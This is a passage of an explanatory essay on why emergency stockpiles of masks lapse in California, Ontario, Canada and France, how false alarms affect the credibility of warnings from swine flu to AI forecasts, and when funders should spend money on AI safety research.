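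Between March 11 and March 24, 2020, the stockpile shipped 90% of its pandemic supplies, including about 12 million N95s. That is fewer than the roughly 19 million that remained of the original 104 million after the 2009 shipments. Fortune (2020) reported that the stockpile was nearly out of protective equipment by April 9.

### Ontario and Canada's federal stock

Ontario, where SARS had caused a provincial emergency in 2003, planned more thoroughly than California. A 2004 plan recommended that hospitals, care homes and doctors keep four weeks of supplies, and the province was to store enough for another four. By 2009 the provincial stockpile was nearly complete, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *COVID-19 Personal Protective Equipment Supply* (2021). But the stockpile's budget covered only storage, and nobody tracked expiry dates or arranged for hospitals to use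 the masks in time.

The auditors, who could not order masks themselves, publicly warned in 2017 that more than 80% of the stock's 26,000 pallets had expired, and that storing the expired goods cost over C$3 million a year. The health ministry had begun a review of the program in 2016 but never completed it. The health minister later testified that a reform to centralise purchasing had delayed restocking.

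On January 22, 2020, Ontario was five days away from its first confirmed case. The auditors compared the stock on that day with the quantities planned in 2006–07, and also counted the new supplies the province had received by the end of 2020:

| Item | Planned stock | Usable in January 2020 | Expired | New supplies by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 55 million | 0 | 3.5 million | 29 million |
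| Other medical masks | 94 million | 0 | 6.5 million | 326 million |
| Gloves | 42 million | 500 | 4.7 million | 590 million |
| Gowns and coveralls | 25 million | 39,603 | 2.2 million | 45 million |
| Face shields and goggles | 13 million | 0 | 0.3 million | 25 million |

The last column gives a rough idea of how much a well-kept stock would have helped. The planned N95s would have covered almost twice what Ontario received that year, but the other masks less than a third and the gloves only 7%. A full stock would have gained the province several months for some goods and a few weeks at most for others. Even a few weeks would have mattered to one care home, which declared an outbreak on March 16, asked for supplies on March 30 and got them on April 21. (Part of that delay arose because the ministry and the home were still clarifying the order.)

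Hospitals had kept their own supplies and managed better. They sent only 2.6% of the requests the province received up to March 18, while family doctors and walk-in clinics sent most of the rest. Ontario had never checked whether anyone was keeping the recommended four weeks' supply.

The federal government assumed that the provinces were prepared. It designed its stockpile for emergencies in which the provinces' own supplies had run out, just as Ontario's was for hospitals and doctors that had run out. This arrangement works when one town floods and its neighbours can help. In early 2020 everyone ran short at the same time, and each reserve depended on another that was also missing.

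Canada's federal stockpile had had a base budget of about C$3 million a year since 2012–13. It also received C$79 million over ten years for particular purchases, such as drugs against smallpox and anthrax. Officials decided how much equipment to hold based on what they could afford, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices*. Internal auditors had reported problems with expired goods in 2010, and some items had no recorded age or expiry date. Records released by the Public Health Agency of Canada (2021) value the expired goods from a warehouse in Regina at C$1.19 million and list disposable face shields there with "no date".

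The masks at Regina dated from 2009 and expired in 2014. Canada's mistake was not ordering replacements then, and closing the warehouse in 2019 removed little protection. News reports have focused on the disposal instead. The Western Standard writes that the Public Health Agency of Canada threw out 8.8 million masks before covid to save about C$900,000 a year in storage. The agency's *Response to MP Green Motion* (2021) lists 8.8 million items for 2018 and 2019, of which about 7.7 million were masks and nearly all the rest gloves. By the end of 2020 the federal government had spent more than C$7 billion on protective equipment and medical devices, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices*. A maintained stock would have avoided only a small part of that spending, because the pandemic used up far more than any planner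 had intended to store.

### Ways to keep a stock fresh

The obvious remedy is rotation, in which stockpile managers send older masks to hospitals for daily use and buy new ones to replace them. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promised this in April 2020, according to Plant's *Trudeau promises stockpile policies overhaul to prevent waste* (2020). In principle nothing expires, and the stock costs little more than storage and the interest on its first purchase.

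Rotation can keep fresh, at most, a stock equal to normal yearly use multiplied by shelf life. Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, distributed 5.5 million N95s in the year to March 2025, so with a five-year shelf life it could rotate a stock of about 27 million, half of what was planned in 2006–07. It also distributed 39 million surgical masks, which last only two years, so it could rotate up to 78 million of those. In practice the limits are lower, because hospitals want goods with some shelf life left.

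Ontario has since tried rotation, with poor results. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Supply Ontario* (2025) found that hospitals took only 3% of the protective equipment that the agency distributed that year, even though it was free. About 90% of hospitals already got supplies through one private buying organisation, and many had long contracts. Hospitals also have their own procedures for approving products, and their staff need a fit test for each model of N95, but the agency offers only one model. The agency also offered goods within 90 days of expiry, but most of the hospitals and care homes that the auditors interviewed found this too short, and several suggested six months. The agency placed 2.6 million of these items, while 225 million expired.

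The rules for donating old stock are also strict. Canada can donate equipment only if the manufacturer will support it for at least two more years (Health Canada, 2021). If that support ends when the shelf life does, a mask with a five-year shelf life must be donated within three years of manufacture.

It may be easier to leave the stock with the people who use it. California now requires hospitals to keep a three-month supply of masks and gowns. A hospital can use its oldest masks first without having to persuade anyone else to accept them. Ontario's hospitals coped better in 2020 because they had voluntarily done something similar. But if the three months is based on normal use, the supply will last only about 11 days in a pandemic that raises use eightfold. Hospitals also pay for the stock, so they have an incentive to let it shrink if nobody inspects it.

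A government can also pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity. A factory doesn't expire in five years, and it can keep producing after a stockpile would have run out. Between October 2020 and April 2021, Ontario signed five-year contracts with local makers for about 200 million surgical masks and 25 million N95s a year. A year's supply of N95s from these contracts would nearly match what the province received in 2020. But they would arrive at about half a million a week, so the province would still need a stockpile for the first months of a pandemic.

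The contracts have kept local production going, but at a high price, because Ontario has to take the masks whether it needs them or not. In 2024–25 it distributed about a fifth of what it bought. Many health organisations had also moved to a more protective type of surgical mask, and the province could not amend all the contracts in time to switch. The auditors expect 376 million surgical masks and 96 million N95s, worth about C$126 million, to expire by 2031. Ontario might spend less if it paid the makers to keep machines and trained workers ready and bought only the masks that people use, but its experience doesn't test that, since it paid for output.

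Extending shelf lives is the cheapest remedy where it works. If tests showed that a five-year mask was still good after seven years, yearly replacement would fall from 20% of the stock to about 14%. In 2020 the value of expired goods depended on what they were. Ontario gave out about 919,000 expired gowns and coveralls, more than 40% of those it had, to users who accepted the risk. But it let people use its expired N95s only to test which size fitted them, and destroyed nearly half. An N95 has to seal against the face and filter the air, so slight decay matters more than in a gown. Some of Canada's federal goods had no recorded expiry date to extend.

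The evidence favours having hospitals keep a modest reserve of everyday goods, subject to inspection, and rotating a central stock no larger than normal use can absorb. Spare capacity is worth considering for the later months of a pandemic. None of this helps with smallpox vaccine or nerve-gas antidotes, which no hospital uses in an ordinary year, so the government has to pay for replacements.

### The stockpiles in 2025 and 2026

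Ontario had too few pandemic supplies at first and then bought too many. Its ministries bought about C$2.7 billion of protective equipment between March 2020 and March 2022, and over the following years the province wrote off C$1.4 billion of pandemic supplies, including intensive-care equipment and test kits. Some of the goods were poor quality because buyers had taken whatever they could get. In March 2025, unusable items still filled about a fifth of the warehouse space. Replacing 11 million N95s a year from 2009 to 2020 would have cost about C$120 million at an assumed C$1 each, less than a tenth of the write-off. This would not have prevented the whole write-off, because the province also had to buy items it had never planned to store in such quantities.

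Canada's federal stock has grown even faster. The agency's president told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Health (*Evidence*, 2026) that the stockpile's budget had risen from C$5 million a year before the pandemic to more than C$220 million, and that it now held assets of about C$1.3 billion. The budget is about 17% of the assets, close to the 20% needed each year to replace goods that last five years, although it presumably has to cover more than replacements. This is the clearest sign that a government has begun to treat a stockpile as a yearly expense. The change may not last, because Health Canada's *The National Emergency Strategic Stockpile's Comprehensive Management Plan* (2024) makes the stock of masks and other everyday goods depend on future funding, so these are again the easiest things to cut.

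The masks from 2020 and 2021 have now reached the end of their five-year shelf life. The agency counted 64 million expired items in December 2025 and had reduced them to about 21 million by the end of January, according to the Western Standard, which puts storage costs since 2023 at C$17 million. Funding doesn't prevent every loss, and in December 2024 an open freezer door destroyed medication worth C$20 million (paNOW's *Feds say $20M loss at emergency stockpile was caused by open freezer* (2026)). Canada's Auditor General is now auditing the program.

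Managers of the US national stockpile agreed in 2023 with the inspector general's advice to seek more annual funding from Congress and rely less on foreign suppliers. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) describes a multibillion-dollar inventory and calls on the health department to coordinate better with the states, localities and tribes that would use it. California has drawn on its pandemic stockpile again, this time for bird flu.

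By March 2025, Canada had also secured 870,000 doses of bird flu vaccine for farmers, vets and others at risk, and more than 95% were still unused when they expired in February 2026 (Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, 2026). That does not make the purchase a mistake, just as 27 years without a major tsunami did not make Fudai's floodgate one. The Public Health Agency of Canada had financial approval to buy more doses, but at the time of the audit it had not decided whether to buy them.

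## How early warnings lose credibility

Some people will regard the warning that led Canada to buy its unused bird flu vaccine as a *false alarm*, a warning that somebody acted on but whose event came later or never came. They may take the next warning less seriously. If this effect is large, it belongs in the calculation of when to act, because a planner who prepares at the right time for an uncertain danger is usually early and so raises many false alarms. People who believe in the effect often point to two influenza campaigns, one in the United States and one in France.

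### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Nobody found a case in the surrounding towns. David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), nevertheless recommended that the government buy vaccine and offer it to the whole population. He thought the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford agreed, and announced the campaign alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines.

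*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes how the campaign lost public confidence. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects, which suggested to the public that something was wrong with it. Newspapers gave the cost as $1.9 billion, though the budget was $137 million. Soon after injections began, three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic, apparently by coincidence. Then doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on December 16. In ten weeks they had vaccinated 45 million people, more than a fifth of the population, and swine flu had not reappeared. The following February a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer as director of the CDC.

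*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* links the 1976 swine flu vaccine to about ten extra cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations. That comes to about 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 22 deaths. In a pandemic like that of 1918, the vaccine would have saved far more lives than that, but no pandemic came.

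Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions with different deadlines. The manufacturers had to start making vaccine almost at once, because they were about to slaughter the roosters they needed for fertilised eggs and then could not have started for months. Injecting people was less urgent. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and announced that injections would begin after a second outbreak of a stated size. One of its advisers had proposed a stockpile at the time.

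Waiting would have been risky. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. That seems optimistic, since the campaign would have taken about 44 weeks to reach 200 million people at its actual pace. A visible danger would have sped it up, but Sencer and Millar recall that health officials expected the virus to spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations.

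Neustadt and Fineberg also criticise how officials described the danger. Sencer refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, so Ford heard only that one was possible and that its probability was unknown. That description would stay true however many months passed without a case, so it gave Ford no reason to reconsider in the summer. More usefully, one adviser had asked Sencer what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead.

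A television reporter told the reviewers, Neustadt and Fineberg, that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and had now lost its innocence. They predicted that for some years critics would accuse the agency of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine. Neither the reporter's opinion nor this prediction shows that fewer people later took precautions. More usefully, they observed that "no pandemic" had always been the likelier outcome and was also the one that could hurt CDC most. Sencer had planned for the worst case and hardly thought about what would happen if no pandemic came.

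### France after 2009

When a different swine flu virus spread around the world in 2009, France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the country later cancelled 50 million of them and received 44 million. It used only 13.4% of the delivered doses, or about 5.9 million, according to a national audit court study cited by the same newspaper. The auditors put the cost of the campaign at €662.6 million, about €110 for each person vaccinated, and complained that the contracts had no clauses for adjusting the quantities. France gave 9.4 million doses to the World Health Organization and burned more than 19 million.

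The pandemic plan assumed a highly lethal bird flu, which early simulations suggested might kill 91,000 to 210,000 people in France (Milon 2011, *Rapport d'information*). It did not specify when the government should consider mass vaccination, so it offered little help against the milder virus that came.

Both houses of parliament held inquiries, and police questioned senior health officials, though nothing came of it. Ten years later, when French nurses lacked masks during the covid pandemic, members of parliament questioned Bachelot again and asked whether the attacks on her had made her successors too cautious. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), she said the mockery had been so violent and unjust that she could understand if some of them were afraid and had perhaps decided that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. She would not say whether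 this had happened.

A 2020 inquiry by the Sénat, the upper house, found that the state's stock consisted of two kinds of mask, which disappeared at different times and for different reasons. The timing seems to fit only if the two are counted together. The state held about 1.7 billion masks in 2009 (Bachelot says 2.2 billion, counting 500 million that she added) and only about 100 million usable ones at the end of 2019.

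The stock of fitted masks, called FFP2, fell from 700 million in 2010 to 700,000 in 2016 because the masks expired and nobody replaced them. In January 2012 the head of the health directorate proposed buying no more until 2014. He argued that the stock was still large, that a new expert opinion had narrowed the recommended uses, and that hospitals had used few of these masks in 2009. Hospitals had kept only 48 million of the 180 million they received. Purchases never resumed, because officials decided in 2013 that employers were responsible for protecting their own staff. The events of 2009 therefore influenced the decision to stop buying, but partly through a legitimate lesson about how many masks people use.

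The stock of surgical masks hardly changed for eight years after the scandal, going from 796 million in 2009 to 714 million at the end of 2017, according to a former head of the directorate. Then laboratory tests showed that masks bought in the mid-2000s did not meet current standards, and in October 2018 the directorate ordered the destruction of 613 million of them. It bought few replacements, although an expert report had recommended a billion masks. Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), in *Santé publique*, calculate that restoring the stock to a billion in 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis.

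Didier Houssin, who ran the directorate until 2011, blames the backlash. He told the senators that the state had more or less abandoned pandemic planning for political and financial reasons, and that critics thought it had done too much between 2005 and 2009. François Bourdillon, who ran the public health agency, offered another explanation: many of the people involved didn't believe masks were useful for the general population, he said, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

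Houssin is probably partly right about the FFP2 masks, but a backlash in 2010 is a poor explanation for a decision in 2018. Expiry dates and tight budgets were enough to make stocks in California and Ontario lapse too, without a scandal over unused vaccine.

### What researchers have measured

Tornado warnings provide better evidence because there are thousands of them, and about three quarters are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for storm strength and other influences on casualties. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But they did not observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they did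 not control for.

Results from surveys of residents are less clear. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and residents had little idea what that share was. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The survey relied on people's own reports of what they do, and at least one earlier survey did find a link between a county's actual share and behaviour.

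*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory test of the effect. Several hundred students played the manager of a road company over 60 simulated winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. Most received advice from a computer that recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, and some players also saw the probability itself.

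| What the players saw | Share of salt recommendations that were false alarms | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecast only | – | $1,084 |
| Advice to salt from 10% | 68% | $1,084 |
| Advice to salt from 20% | 64% | $1,050 |
| Advice to salt from 30% | 60% | $1,033 |
| Advice to salt from 20%, with the probability | 64% | $991 |
| Best possible decisions | – | $920 |

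Very frequent false alarms made the advice to salt roads useless. But raising the threshold for recommending salt from a 20% to a 30% chance of freezing made no statistically significant difference to costs, trust or how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability to the advice, by contrast, saved about $59 a night. The effect of false alarms may look small here partly because their share was so similar across versions of the advice. Even the version with the highest threshold, 40%, was wrong more than half the time.

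Bad first impressions may also last. In an earlier experiment with the same task, players who began with inaccurate forecasts later rated their trust in accurate ones at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for players who saw the accurate forecasts first.

These results matter to anyone considering warning less often to protect their credibility. Suppose a weather service issues 100 warnings, 25 of them before real tornadoes, and 60% of people take shelter each time. With a stricter threshold, it issues 60 warnings, 20 of them before real tornadoes. The share of people who take shelter would then have to rise from 60% to 75% to protect as many people as before, although false alarms would only have fallen from 75% to 67% of warnings. American forecasters have raised their threshold. They now miss more tornadoes and give less notice, but Simmons sees merit in the change, according to The Christian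 Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

### Three warnings about AI

AI warnings are much rarer than tornado warnings, so the public has little chance to learn how reliable they are. People's memory of past AI warnings depends heavily on how the press reported them.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it was worried about uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Headlines exaggerated this, calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

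Many researchers called OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt, and the model turned out to be fairly harmless. But OpenAI had described the danger correctly and was a few years early. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models to write comments and articles, though none had gained much of an audience. The episode did not discredit caution about releases either. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it, which also suited its business.

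In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They wanted the time to develop shared safety rules, and wrote that they were not asking for a pause in AI development in general, a distinction many news reports left out. The signatories also didn't predict a disaster within six months, so the absence of one does not count against them.

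No major laboratory announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched an AI company that July. Companies have since trained models far more powerful than GPT-4. Official interest in AI risk grew at first, which suggests that the letter didn't immediately damage its supporters' credibility. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. By early 2025 the mood had changed, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. As with the French masks, the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Warnings that hadn't come true may have contributed, but so may a new government and competition with China.

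Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI had an even chance of transforming the world by about 2050, and two years later she moved the date to about 2040. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the estimate was 2047.

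The best-known move in the other direction followed *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and far surpasses humans by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because it may have only, say, a 15% chance. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

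A reader could easily take the revision as an admission of a false alarm, although 2027 had not begun. It is also less useful to planners than it sounds. Someone who wants to be ready by the 10th percentile of the possible dates needs to know how the early part of the range has moved, which a headline about one central date doesn't show.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning can also lose credibility because it worked. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem. January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures, and many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a hoax.

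Engineers reply that little went wrong because they had repaired the programs. Some errors they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

The economist John Quiggin made the best case for the sceptics in 2005. He pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia, and many small businesses and schools, had prepared much less and had hardly more trouble. He argued that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. The comparison makes his argument a serious one, but the organisations and countries that prepared less often relied less on computers, and they benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. A fair test would compare repaired and unrepaired copies of the same program. Without one, nobody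 knows how much of the spending was unnecessary, though it is reasonable to believe that banks and power companies had to do the work and that a good deal of the other spending was not needed.

### Warnings that survive a quiet year

The experiments support stating a probability in a warning, which also makes the warning easier to judge fairly afterwards. If officials give each of ten unrelated dangers a 10% chance and one of them happens, their estimates look sound, but they would have raised nine false alarms had they announced that all ten were coming.

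However, giving people a probability can make them less likely to prepare for a rare disaster. In the earlier road-salting experiment, when the chance of frost was barely high enough to justify salt, players who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. To most people, a 20% chance sounds like a reason to do nothing. LeClerc and Joslyn's players did best when they got both a probability and a recommendation. An official who reports a 5% chance of a catastrophe should therefore also explain why 5% is enough to act on.

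The evidence for stating conditions in advance comes from cases, not experiments. If the US government had promised in 1976 to start swine flu injections only after a second outbreak, it would have had an unused stock of vaccine and no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome to explain. In France, contracts with adjustable quantities would have made it cheaper for the government to change its plans. It also helps to say beforehand which outcome is most likely. Ford could have told Americans in March that swine flu would probably not return, and that the vaccine was insurance in case it did.

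There is less evidence about how admitting revisions affects credibility. OpenAI and *AI 2027* were both open about their doubts, and headlines left most of them out. Still, a forecaster who never revises a date will eventually be wrong in public when it passes. Revisions probably do less damage if the forecaster publishes them on a fixed schedule, whichever way the dates have moved, and gives the whole range each time. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasts, though an experiment like LeClerc and Joslyn's could do it cheaply.

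## When AI safety research is worth paying for

People who believe the warnings about AI still have to decide when to pay for research that might reduce the danger. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared the reasons for doing such work early and late. (An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.)

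Ord, a philosopher, argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. A researcher who spends ten years on AI safety may discover afterwards that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She could have chosen better if she had waited, so, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes.

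But some early work makes later work more valuable. If a whole field is preparing for the wrong danger, an early correction saves more effort than a late one. People who learn a skill early have more years to use it. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, with each step building on the last. He was least sure of this last argument, because the business examples he knew involved a lead of a couple of years at most.

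Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting people or improving the field's direction could produce ten times as much value. At the time, surveyed experts gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Ord therefore advised spending the next decade, which ended in 2024, mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most specific research for later. He allowed some exceptions, because a little early research can show whether a danger is credible, and a movement with nothing concrete to do has trouble keeping its members.

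### How safety spending ages

Ord's argument implies that funders should ask how quickly each purchase loses its value, as a stockpile manager does with masks. Spending on training people and building institutions loses its value slowly, because a researcher who learned on one kind of model can move to the next, but funders have to keep paying salaries.

Contacts inside AI companies age faster. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that influence over developers loses half its value in about 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may fall behind and new ones may appear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

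Proofs in general theory, such as the mathematics of rational choice, stay correct, but people may never build the kind of AI they describe. Methods tied to one kind of model lose their value when designs change. Cook and Corlouer guess that 1% to 30% of research on the large language models of 2022 (programs trained on huge amounts of text) would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. That means losing about 4% to 15% of the value each year for 28 years.

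Tests of current models lose their value fastest, because the results are of little use once a company replaces the model. But nobody can postpone these tests, because someone has to decide now whether the current model is safe to release. They are worth paying for whenever a bad release could do serious harm, even if much more dangerous systems are decades away. Testers can also apply their skills to the next model.

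### What became of the early work

Some AI safety research funded before large language models became less useful once they arrived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, took up AI safety in 2005 and concentrated on general theory. In 2016 its researchers published logical induction, a theory of how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The theory did not depend on how engineers would build AI, which seemed an advantage when nobody knew how they would. Companies then built AI by training large networks on text, and they could use little of the theory.

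In December 2020 MIRI announced that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. Neither announcement was a judgement on MIRI's earlier mathematical work, because the 2017 programme was a separate effort and the 2024 decision was largely based on how little time MIRI thought was left.

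Learning from human feedback, a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, has lasted much better. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A program learned to predict the answers, and the robot then practised until that program rated it highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

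OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained with the same method. The method carried over from robots and video games to a very different kind of AI because it needs only a person who can say which of two results is better.

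Christiano later judged this work worthwhile in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't do much about harder safety problems until they have a simple solution working. Critics object that the method helped companies turn language models into profitable products, and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. Christiano thought this effect was small, partly because companies would have developed something similar anyway. But if so, the safety benefit of having the method early was also smaller than it looks, which is one of Ord's reasons for waiting.

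Two cases can't show which kind of research holds up best, especially when people are judging their own work. The evidence for investing in people has the same weakness. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord didn't know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. But people who tried to found a field in 2016 and failed are less likely to write about it.

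### How fast to spend a fixed sum

The debate among donors over whether to give now or later predates their models of when AI will arrive. In 2020 Michael Dickens and others argued that a donor who cares almost as much about the future as about the present should invest first and give more later. On the simplifying assumption that every doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of extra good, the donor should spend a fixed share of their capital each year, equal to their discount rate, whatever the investments earn. A donor with a 1% discount rate should therefore spend 1% of their capital a year.

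The prospect of AI arriving changes this, because any money unspent by then may be useless. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the donor should spend about 5% a year if AI has an even chance of arriving within 18 years, and about 10% a year if it has an even chance of arriving within eight.

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model. One funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety, which they put at about $4 billion in 2022. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, roughly the recent growth in the movement's funds, and by 8.5% later. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and both have diminishing returns. Spending twice as much in a year buys only 23% more research or 15% more influence. If *x* is the yearly spending on research, the stock of research *R* grows each year by

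*x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

Only the second term goes out of date. Influence follows a similar formula but fades faster. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, eventually costing 50 times as much as in 2015.

Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so improvements add much more in the middle of the curve than at either end. To score a spending plan, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year. They discount the result by 2% a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes, and add up all the years. A computer then searches for the plan with the highest score.

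The best plan depends on when AGI has an even chance of having arrived and on how hard it is to make it safe. These are the average shares of capital to spend each year until 2030:

| Making AGI safe is | Even chance by 2030 | Even chance by 2040 | Even chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were then spending at most 3%. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, only rapid spending can help. If it is hard and AGI is far away, the funder should save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan improves the score by 39% if the difficulty is medium and the middle date for AGI is 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and the middle date is 2050.

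Cook chose the model's roughly 40 inputs and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. The authors think the model's biggest weakness is that it hardly accounts for research that others fund. If others fund most of the research, the funder's schedule makes little difference. The range of 5% to 35% is therefore better evidence that 3% was low than a guide to any particular budget.

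### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer based their estimate on $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, whose donors pay for much AI safety work. More than half, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. If the money for AI safety shrank in proportion, funders who kept giving the same amount went from spending 3% of their money to spending about 6%. Halving the starting money lowers the model's score from 0.32 to 0.22. It probably also lowers the best spending rate, because a poorer funder has to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

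Forecast dates have moved closer, which favours faster spending. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2040 as the middle date for AGI, 18 years away. In March 2026 Ord put his own middle date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, about 12 years away. Twelve years falls between the table's first two columns, whose dates were 8 and 18 years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. For a problem of medium difficulty, that suggests spending between 12% and 30% of capital a year. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle date of 2030 is now closer than any the table covers.

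Ord mainly advises against planning for a single date. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 100. Slow projects can be worthwhile even if AI may arrive soon. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI's possible arrival.

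On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Broad Timelines* agrees that the timing is uncertain but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival, and expects this to do little harm if AI takes longer. Another is sceptical because AI companies also use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more powerful systems. But a funder need not choose between preparing for early and late arrival, since a grant to test this year's models and a five-year training programme can both be worth their cost.

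### Saving money for AI researchers

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should save most of their money for the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI does the research that improves AI. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they say that donors who take AI seriously can expect their investments to grow 10-fold or even 100-fold. During the intelligence explosion, donors could use that money to hire very large numbers of AI researchers.

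They do not see AGI as a deadline for spending, whereas Cook and Corlouer's basic model treats money left over when AGI arrives as worthless. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version in which an alarm sounds a year before AGI and the funder can then spend a fifth of the remaining money. This raised the score by 56% and, to their surprise, made the best plan spend faster *before* the alarm.

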